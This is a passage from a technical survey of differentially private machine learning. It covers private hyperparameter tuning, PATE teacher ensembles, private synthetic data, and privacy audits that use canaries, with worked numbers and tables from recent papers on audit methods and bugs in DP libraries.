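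| Average number of runs | Fixed number, all counted | Liu and Talwar's stopping rule | Logarithmic distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 33.5 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

A search over a hundred settings can have an ε less than twice that of one run. In their own test, which tuned the learning rate of a network on MNIST, drawing the number of runs from a Poisson distribution did best. This distribution rarely gives a number far below the average.

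In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked whether these bounds are too pessimistic. In general they are not. The researchers constructed a mechanism for which the bound is 3 and the true value is 2.96. DP-SGD seems to leak less than the bound allows, and they proved tighter bounds for it. When each run had ε = 4, the original bound for the search was 6.79, but their strongest simulated attack, which used an otherwise empty dataset and a rigged score, showed only that the true ε was at least 4.28 to 4.68. Attacks with normal data and scoring showed only that it was at least about 2. Because the strongest attack exceeded 4, the ε of one run is not a valid guarantee for the whole search, even if a realistic attacker gains little from the search.

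The bounds require settings to be drawn independently of earlier results, but many developers use Bayesian search, which picks each setting based on how the previous ones did. Ponomareva and colleagues wrote in 2023 that private tuning was still in its infancy. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) has since made progress on runs with different privacy budgets. With its method, a developer can try ε = 1, 2 and 4 for a total privacy loss of roughly twice the ε of whichever model is released. Because this total depends on the data, an ordinary differential privacy guarantee also requires a privacy filter.

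*Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) extends the sparse vector idea to whole training runs. The method trains several times with each setting on a list and stops at the first setting that succeeds often enough. The developer can make the total ε as small as they like, but the test becomes less accurate as the total shrinks relative to the ε of each run. Suppose the developer wants a setting that succeeds half the time and accepts a 10% chance of error. If each run uses a tenth of the total ε, the test is guaranteed to reject the hundredth setting only if that setting succeeds less than about 0.2% of the time. If each run uses a hundredth, that figure rises to about 29%, but few neural networks train well on a hundredth of the budget.

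### What researchers do in practice

Many papers still report the ε of a single run, leaving out the search for settings. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) states that its search is outside the guarantee and that this would be unacceptable on a real problem. It argues that noise in the search would blur the comparison between methods, and that counting the search would affect every method equally. This is reasonable for a comparison, but the reported accuracy does not show what a developer with private data could get at that ε. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, say only that developers should "ideally" count the search.

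Other papers count tuning toward the total privacy loss. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) uses half of its total μ to choose the learning rate from a small grid. It caps each example's validation loss at 5 to limit any one record's influence on the choice, then trains once more on all the data. The squares of the μ values for the two steps add up to the square of the total, which leaves 87% of the total μ for the final run.

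Another option is to search fewer settings. The method in *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) adjusts the learning rate during a single run, using noisy values of the loss. It uses about 1% of the privacy budget on these values and 99% on the gradients.

Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, tune the learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one. The usual transfer rules fail under differential privacy because the noise in a layer gets stronger as the layer gets wider, while clipping holds the gradient to a fixed length. The paper's rules adjust the small model's noise and clipping so that each layer has the same ratio of noise to gradient as in the large model. On several types of network, the transferred rate performed at least as well as one tuned directly. The method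 saves computation, but it reduces the privacy loss only if the small runs use public data, since runs on the private data add to the total.

### Pooling the votes of many models

Report-noisy-max can also be used to train a model. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE. The developer splits the private data into, say, 250 parts that share no records and trains an ordinary model, a teacher, on each. Each teacher votes on the label for a new image, and report-noisy-max selects the winning label. The developer then trains a separate model, the student, on the selected labels and publishes only the student.

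Each person's record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change only one vote, lowering one count by 1 and raising another by 1. With Laplace noise of scale 20 added to each count, the label satisfies ε = 0.1. If 200 teachers vote for "7" and 50 for "1", the noise reverses the result about once in 760 votes. If the lead were only 20 votes, the noise would reverse it more than a quarter of the time, so PATE needs many teachers that mostly agree.

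The student's images must be public because it trains on them directly, with nothing to protect them. The teachers supply the labels, but each label adds privacy loss. They therefore label only a few images, and the student learns the general structure of the images from the rest. In the test on MNIST, the teachers labelled 100 of the student's 9,000 images.

The individual teachers were right 84% of the time and their noisy vote 93%, but the student reached 98.0% because it also learned from the unlabelled images. Papernot and colleagues reported ε = 2.04 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for this result, whereas DP-SGD had reached 97% at ε = 8. Part of the student's advantage comes from a better network, which scored about one percentage point higher without privacy than the one used with DP-SGD.

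Basic composition over 100 labels gives ε = 10, and the advanced rule tightens this to 5.8. Both bounds hold for every dataset. The lower figure of 2.04 comes from an analysis that counts a smaller privacy loss when the teachers nearly all agree, since changing one vote then makes almost no difference to the outcome. How strongly they agree depends on the private data, so the resulting ε does too, and publishing it leaks a little information. Papernot and colleagues describe how to add noise to this ε but reported the exact value.

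The parts of the system have different protection:

- The guarantee covers the student and anything that people later do with it, by post-processing.
- The teachers have no protection, so the developer must keep them secret or delete them.
- The public images have none either, and the student may memorize them.

The proof assumes that changing one record could change a teacher completely, so the guarantee covers all the data behind a teacher, not just a single record. If each of 250 hospitals trains one teacher, the student's ε applies to everything any one hospital contributed. The ε from DP-SGD with example-level clipping applies only to a single example.

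PATE also works with any type of model, including decision trees, which have no gradients to clip. It works badly when there is too little data to train hundreds of competent teachers or when there are many possible answers. Generating text, for example, would require a vote on each word, with tens of thousands of words to choose from.

The CIFAR-10 results that Bao and Bindschaedler collected suggest that its advantage on images is now small. A later method in the same family reached 70.8% accuracy at ε = 2.92, using some CIFAR-10 images without their labels as public data. Two approaches with no public data reached 68.3% and 69.3% at ε = 3. But private training on top of a network pretrained on public ImageNet images reached 92.7% at ε = 2. Developers with good public data usually gain more by using it for pretraining.

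### Synthetic data

An organization that wants to share a dataset without yet knowing what questions people will ask can publish artificial records that resemble the real ones. If a differentially private mechanism produced the artificial records, analysts can run any analysis on them with no further privacy loss, as *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching* (2026) notes.

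The usual way to generate a synthetic table is to measure some statistics with noise, fit a model to them and draw records from the model. Suppose a hospital counts its patients in each of the four combinations of smoking or not and having lung disease or not. Each patient is counted in only one combination, so adding Laplace noise of scale 1 to each count gives ε = 1. The hospital then turns the noisy counts into proportions and draws as many artificial patients as it wants.

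These records will show the link between smoking and lung disease quite accurately, but they can't show relationships that the hospital did not measure. If the hospital fills in each artificial patient's age from a separate noisy count of ages, age will appear unrelated to lung disease.

Generating more synthetic records does not add information about the real population. If 15% of a sample of 1,000 real patients have the disease, the estimated rate in the wider population has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. An analyst who treats a million synthetic patients generated from that sample as real would calculate a standard error of 0.04 points, about 30 times too small.

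Text and images need a different approach because no short list of counts describes them. The developer trains a generative model with DP-SGD, or fine-tunes a public one, and draws samples from it. The guarantee covers the model too, so the developer could publish it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, still recommends releasing only the samples because that is safer. Attackers then cannot query the model or inspect its parameters, and the developer can delete the model. This matters most when ε is large and the guarantee is weak. The guide also suggests that, with a suitable ε and attack tests, synthetic data can count as fully anonymous. That claim seems too strong for text, where one person's details may be spread over many privacy units.

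The guide describes adoption of private synthetic data as "not yet wide" and the field as contentious even among experts. The International Organization for Migration and Microsoft published one such dataset, on human trafficking, in December 2022, according to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026).

*SYNAPSE* (2026), a research system, uses synthetic data to let organizations pool their experience of which software tools an AI assistant should use for which requests, without sharing the requests themselves. Half of ε goes to a noisy count of how often each tool was the right one, and half to a private generator that writes synthetic requests. A record that involves one tool adds 1 to its count, and a record that involves four adds 1/2 to each, so that every record has the same total influence, measured by the sum of squares. An assistant then handles a new request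 by finding the most similar synthetic one and using its tool.

At ε = 4, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 2.45. A tool that was right for 500 requests therefore gets a count within about 5 of the truth, so the data are reliable for common tools but almost uninformative about rare ones. The system generates requests for a tool only if its noisy count passes a threshold. With the threshold at one standard deviation, a tool with a true count of zero still passes 16% of the time. In one test, 1,602 tools had no records. Between 257 and 266 of them received artificial requests at this threshold, and between 686 and 703 did when the threshold was zero.

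A higher threshold would remove most of these invented uses, along with the real uses of rare tools. The same trade-off applies to synthetic health data, where a group of three patients with an unusual combination of conditions is indistinguishable from an empty cell, so researchers cannot use the data to establish that such patients exist. Karmitsa and colleagues list biased representation and unfairness among the main problems of private synthetic data.

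## Testing whether a training run keeps its promise

A privacy accountant calculates ε for an algorithm as specified. If the training program does something else, that ε may not hold for the model. A developer may scale the noise to the wrong clipping norm, run more steps than planned or, as many have done, shuffle the data and report the ε for Poisson subsampling. These mistakes don't make training fail, and the model may even perform better than expected because it received too little noise.

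An audit checks for such errors by attacking the trained model. If a membership inference attack works better than some value of ε allows, the true ε must be larger than that value. The audit therefore gives a lower bound on ε, which can be compared with the accountant's upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, the code or the proof is almost certainly wrong. If it is lower, the true value could lie anywhere between them.

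### An audit with a thousand runs

The auditor first makes a canary, an example designed to be easy to detect, such as a blank or mislabelled image. The auditor trains many models with the canary in the data and equally many without it, then measures the canary's loss on each finished model. A low loss suggests that the model trained on the canary, so the auditor answers "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold. Counting the answers gives a true and a false positive rate, and rearranging the definition of differential privacy gives

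ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

The auditor estimates both rates from a limited number of runs, and so uses the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate that are plausible given the counts. Suppose there are 1,000 runs of each kind, and the auditor flags 300 of those with the canary and 10 of those without it. The raw rates of 30% and 1% give an estimate of ε = 3.4. With 95% confidence for each rate, the true positive rate is at least 27.6% and the false positive rate is at most 1.7%, so the auditor can conclude only that ε ≥ 2.8.

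The number of runs limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can certify, even when the attack is perfect. If the auditor makes no errors in 1,000 runs of each kind, the false positive rate could still be 0.3%, since a rate that high produces no false positives in 1,000 runs 5% of the time. Likewise, the true positive rate could be as low as 99.7%. The audit can then certify only that ε is at least ln(0.997/0.003), or about 5.8, even for a program that publishes its entire training set. Certifying a lower bound of 8 would take about 8,900 error-free runs of each kind.

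Many auditors get past this ceiling by assuming that the model's guarantee has the form of Gaussian differential privacy. They find the smallest μ consistent with the limits on the error rates and convert it to ε. The same perfect record then gives μ ≥ 5.5, which means ε ≥ 38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This bound is valid only if the assumption holds. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, prove that the assumption can fail for steps with Poisson subsampling and for a final model whose earlier versions stay secret.

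Another common shortcut is to try many thresholds on the same models and report the best result, which can make chance look like leakage. A valid audit chooses the threshold on some models and measures the error rates on others. Modi and colleagues audited 400 models they had trained on MNIST with DP-SGD at a proven ε of 10. The audit gave an ε of 3.7 with both shortcuts, 1.1 without the Gaussian assumption, and 0.2 when they also set aside half the models for choosing the threshold.

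### Many canaries in one run

Training a large language model 2,000 times to audit it is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that needs only one run. The auditor creates many canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses whether each canary was included, and may abstain when a canary's score is unclear.

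This is valid even though all the guesses come from the same model, because the coins are independent. Relying on the group rule instead would allow 1,000 canaries a joint ε a thousand times larger, which would make the audit useless. Suppose δ = 0, fix the output of the training, and consider the coins one at a time. Each coin starts with even odds, and the output can change those odds by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the earlier coins were. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). So the auditor is no more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than a coin with that bias is to land heads that many times in the same number of flips. A positive δ adds a small correction.

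If the auditor guesses 1,000 coin flips and gets them all right, the audit certifies ε ≥ 5.8, the same bound that 2,000 training runs would give. If 900 of the guesses are right, it certifies ε ≥ 2.0. On CIFAR-10, for a model trained with a proven ε of 4, an auditor who saw every training step certified ε ≥ 1.8.

According to *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), the method gives a loose bound even for plain Gaussian noise with the best possible settings. This is probably because the proof allows for randomized response, in which every guess is equally reliable, while Gaussian noise gives most canaries ambiguous scores. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.67), an auditor who guesses every coin is right about 80% of the time, which certifies an ε of at most 1.4. Guessing only the canaries with extreme scores is more accurate but leaves fewer guesses to count.

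Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the canaries' scores directly instead of turning them into guesses. Each canary has a gradient with a single non-zero entry, and the auditor adds up that entry over all the noisy gradients. The sum is pure noise if the canary was left out of training, and otherwise also contains one clipping norm for every step that drew the canary. In their run of 2,500 steps, with σ = 2.62 and a sampling rate of 8.2%, the centres of the two resulting bell curves are 1.56 standard deviations apart. The auditor estimates the centre and width of each curve from the canaries, then reports the smallest ε that fits the estimates.

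They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and a claimed ε of 8, first with correct code and then with three deliberate errors. The table compares their audit with the 2023 method and with a 2025 method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri.

| Training code | True ε | 2023 method | 2025 method | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
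| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Noise scaled for half the clipping norm | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |

An audit reveals an error only when its result exceeds the claimed ε of 8. The 2023 method detected none of the three errors, including one that nearly tripled ε. The 2025 method detected two, and the new one detected all three. The improvement depends on the scores following bell curves, which they did in this run. Calibration errors like these only shift or widen the curves, but an error that exposed a few examples completely would change the curves' shape, and the new method might miss it.

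### What the attacker sees

A privacy accountant computes ε for an attacker who sees the noisy gradient of every step, on a worst-case dataset. When auditors have the same powers, their lower bounds on ε come close to the proven value, as Nasr and colleagues first showed in 2021 and 2023 with many training runs. The accountant therefore does not greatly overestimate the privacy loss against that attacker.

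A real attacker usually sees only the published model, and can at most add an example to the training data. Audits under these conditions find much less leakage. In the table, the two results at a proven ε of 10 come from Modi and colleagues and use both statistical shortcuts, so a strict audit would give lower values.

| Attacker sees | Attacker controls | Model | Proven ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
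| Every step | Gradients | CIFAR-10 classifier | 8 | 6.7 |
| Final model | One image | MNIST classifier | 10 | 3.7 |
| Final model | One image | CIFAR-10 classifier | 10 | 2.9 |
| Final model | Text with unused tokens | Gemma 2, fine-tuned on conversations | 8 | 2.1 |

Some audits of final models come within about 30% of the proven ε, but they need favourable conditions. Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose worst-case starting parameters for the model, and Cebere, Bellet and Papernot let the attacker control gradients. The other training data also matter. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) found that planting a malicious gradient worked well against the final model when every other example had a gradient of zero, but poorly when the other examples were real images. With real images, planting a malicious input worked better.

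### Is the accountant too pessimistic about a final model?

For some simple problems, theorists have proved that a developer who publishes only the final model can claim a smaller ε. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, the final model's privacy loss levels off, while the accountant's total keeps growing with every step. These proofs don't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

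Steinke and colleagues propose a heuristic for neural networks, which is to calculate ε as if the loss were linear. The gradient of each example would then stay the same throughout training, and the final model would depend only on the sum of all the clipped gradients and all the noise. The attacker has to tell apart two distributions:

- without the canary, normal noise with variance Tσ² after T steps (in units of the clipping norm)
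- with the canary, the same noise plus the number of steps that drew it, which follows a binomial distribution with T trials and probability q

The resulting ε is exact for a linear loss but only an estimate for a neural network. The developer can calculate it before training. In the realistic experiments, it was higher than every audit result but often far below the proven ε.

| Model | Batch size | Proven ε | Heuristic ε | Audited ε |
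|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches need less noise per step, so a step that draws the canary exposes it more, and the accountant's bound on ε has to include that exposure. But in the final model, the noise from all the other steps also hides the canary, so the heuristic hardly changes. The models were about equally good at every batch size. Steinke and colleagues conclude that large batches may not be necessary for privacy. That holds for a developer who trusts the heuristic, but a developer who has to prove a small ε still needs large batches.

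In long runs, the heuristic can give a much smaller ε than the proof. For plain DP-SGD with VaultGemma's noise, batch size and number of steps, and a constant learning rate, the heuristic gives an ε of about 0.1, while the proof gives 2. The audit by Agrawal and colleagues certified 6.7 where the proof gives 8. Their auditor saw every step but used only the sum, for which the heuristic gives about 7.5, so their method could not have reached 8. This accounts for about a third of the remaining gap.

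Steinke and colleagues also built cases in which the heuristic underestimates ε. The mildest uses a regularizer, an extra term in training that pulls the parameters toward zero. With three steps, σ = 1, q = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the heuristic gives ε = 2.22, but if the regularizer halves the parameters at every step, the true value is 2.27. In a range of similar cases, the true value exceeded the heuristic by at most 3%.

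The heuristic fails completely in other cases. In one, an artificial regularizer shifts each parameter's value to the next position before every update and magnifies it. The final parameters then contain a noisy record of every step, so publishing them reveals as much as publishing the whole run. In another case, without a regularizer, the other training examples are chosen so that the parameters store the same record. An audit of that final model matched the accountant's ε.

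Both constructions are contrived, and nobody expects ordinary data to behave this way. But differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, so these constructions rule out a general theorem that gives DP-SGD a smaller ε whenever only the final model is public. A proof of a smaller ε would have to assume something about the loss or the data.

### A filter that audits cannot see through

Modi and colleagues instead changed the training so that audits detect less leakage while the proven ε stays the same. After each epoch, they score each training example by the largest entry in its gradient and drop the five highest-scoring examples in each class. Dropped examples contribute nothing to later steps. Over 100 epochs, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

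Dropping data on the basis of private gradients would normally add privacy loss, but it does not here because each score depends only on the example and the current model, which is already private. Suppose one dataset has examples with scores 9, 7 and 4, and its neighbour also has the target, with a score of 8. Dropping the two highest-scoring examples from each leaves 4 in the first dataset and 7 and 4 in the second, so the two still differ by one example. The usual composition proof therefore applies to the remaining steps. If the scores depended on an average over the data, the target could change every example's score, and the proof would fail. The argument also requires an algorithm that does not depend on the order of the examples, so it does not cover DP-FTRL.

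At a proven ε of 10, the filter lowered the audited ε on MNIST from 3.7 to 0 for a blank canary and from 2.5 to 0.7 for a mislabelled one. For the CIFAR-10 canary that had given 2.9, it fell to 0. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 comparisons. The exception was on a dataset of shopping records, where it fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. Modi and colleagues also tried to design an image that the filter would overlook, but the filter still dropped it after an average of 17 epochs or fewer.

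One reading is that these models leak very little to someone who sees only the final version. The filter removes unusual examples, which are most at risk, before the model memorizes them. On this view the proven ε of 10 is far too pessimistic, and theorists should look for a better proof.

The other reading is that the audits miss leakage because auditors choose canaries that stand out, and the filter deletes whatever stands out. Modi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and they found attacks that defeat the filter when the attacker controls gradients. In one, 500 canaries push a parameter one way and 600 slightly weaker ones push it back by the same total amount. Without the filter, the two groups cancel. With it, the stronger group is removed and the weaker one is exposed, which raises the audited ε for all the canaries together from 4.4 to 27.3. This does not contradict the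 proven ε, which covers one example at a time. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the attack with ordinary inputs.

I think the second reading is safer for anyone reporting a guarantee. An attacker who sees every step and chooses the dataset can include enough high-scoring decoys to keep the target in training, so the worst case has not improved. The evidence about realistic attackers is also limited. With strict statistics and half the models set aside, most audits without the filter also gave 0, so they cannot show how much the filter helped.

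The filter also has a drawback that the audited ε does not measure. It would protect people in small groups largely by leaving their data out of training. On a version of MNIST in which 5% of each class had an unusual colour, the program dropped 21% to 28% of the unusual images and less than 1% of the others. When only 0.5% were unusual, it dropped all of the unusual images.

### Bugs in real code

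Audits that attack a finished model can show that something is wrong but not where. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, describe a test that checks the program's internal steps. It runs the code on one dataset and records the output of every noise-adding step, then reruns it on a neighbouring dataset, replacing each of those outputs with the recorded one. Anything computed only from these outputs should be identical in both runs. If it differs, private data have leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on them.

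The test also compares the values that enter each noise-adding step. Suppose a program counts its records, doubles the count, and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. With three records in one dataset and four in the other, the values are 6 and 8, which differ by 2, so the program adds half the noise it needs. Two runs on tiny datasets are enough to find this error and identify the faulty step. If the developer does not trust the noise generator, a slower version of the test runs each noise-adding step many times on its own to estimate that step's privacy loss.

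Cebere and colleagues applied the method to 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, SmartNoise SDK and Diffprivlib, and found 13 violations of the claimed guarantees. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. The bugs included wrong sensitivities in data preparation and decisions that depended on private records. Wang and colleagues found another kind of bug in Opacus, which divided by a batch size that depended on the data.

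A passed audit shows only that one attack, on one canary and one dataset, did not find a violation. The batch-size error in Opacus can go undetected at one dataset size but be serious at another. Google's extraction test on VaultGemma found no memorization in random samples, but a later test found some in repeated texts. An audit that plants each canary once does not measure leakage of a text that appears in seven training sequences.

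Audits are most likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a bug writes one person's record into the model's files in one run out of 10,000. That alone raises δ to at least 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual 10⁻⁵. An audit with 1,000 runs that include the person's record and 1,000 that don't would miss the failure about 90% of the time. Even if the record turned up in one run, that would be too little evidence to certify a lower bound on ε above zero. Finding such a bug requires reading the code.
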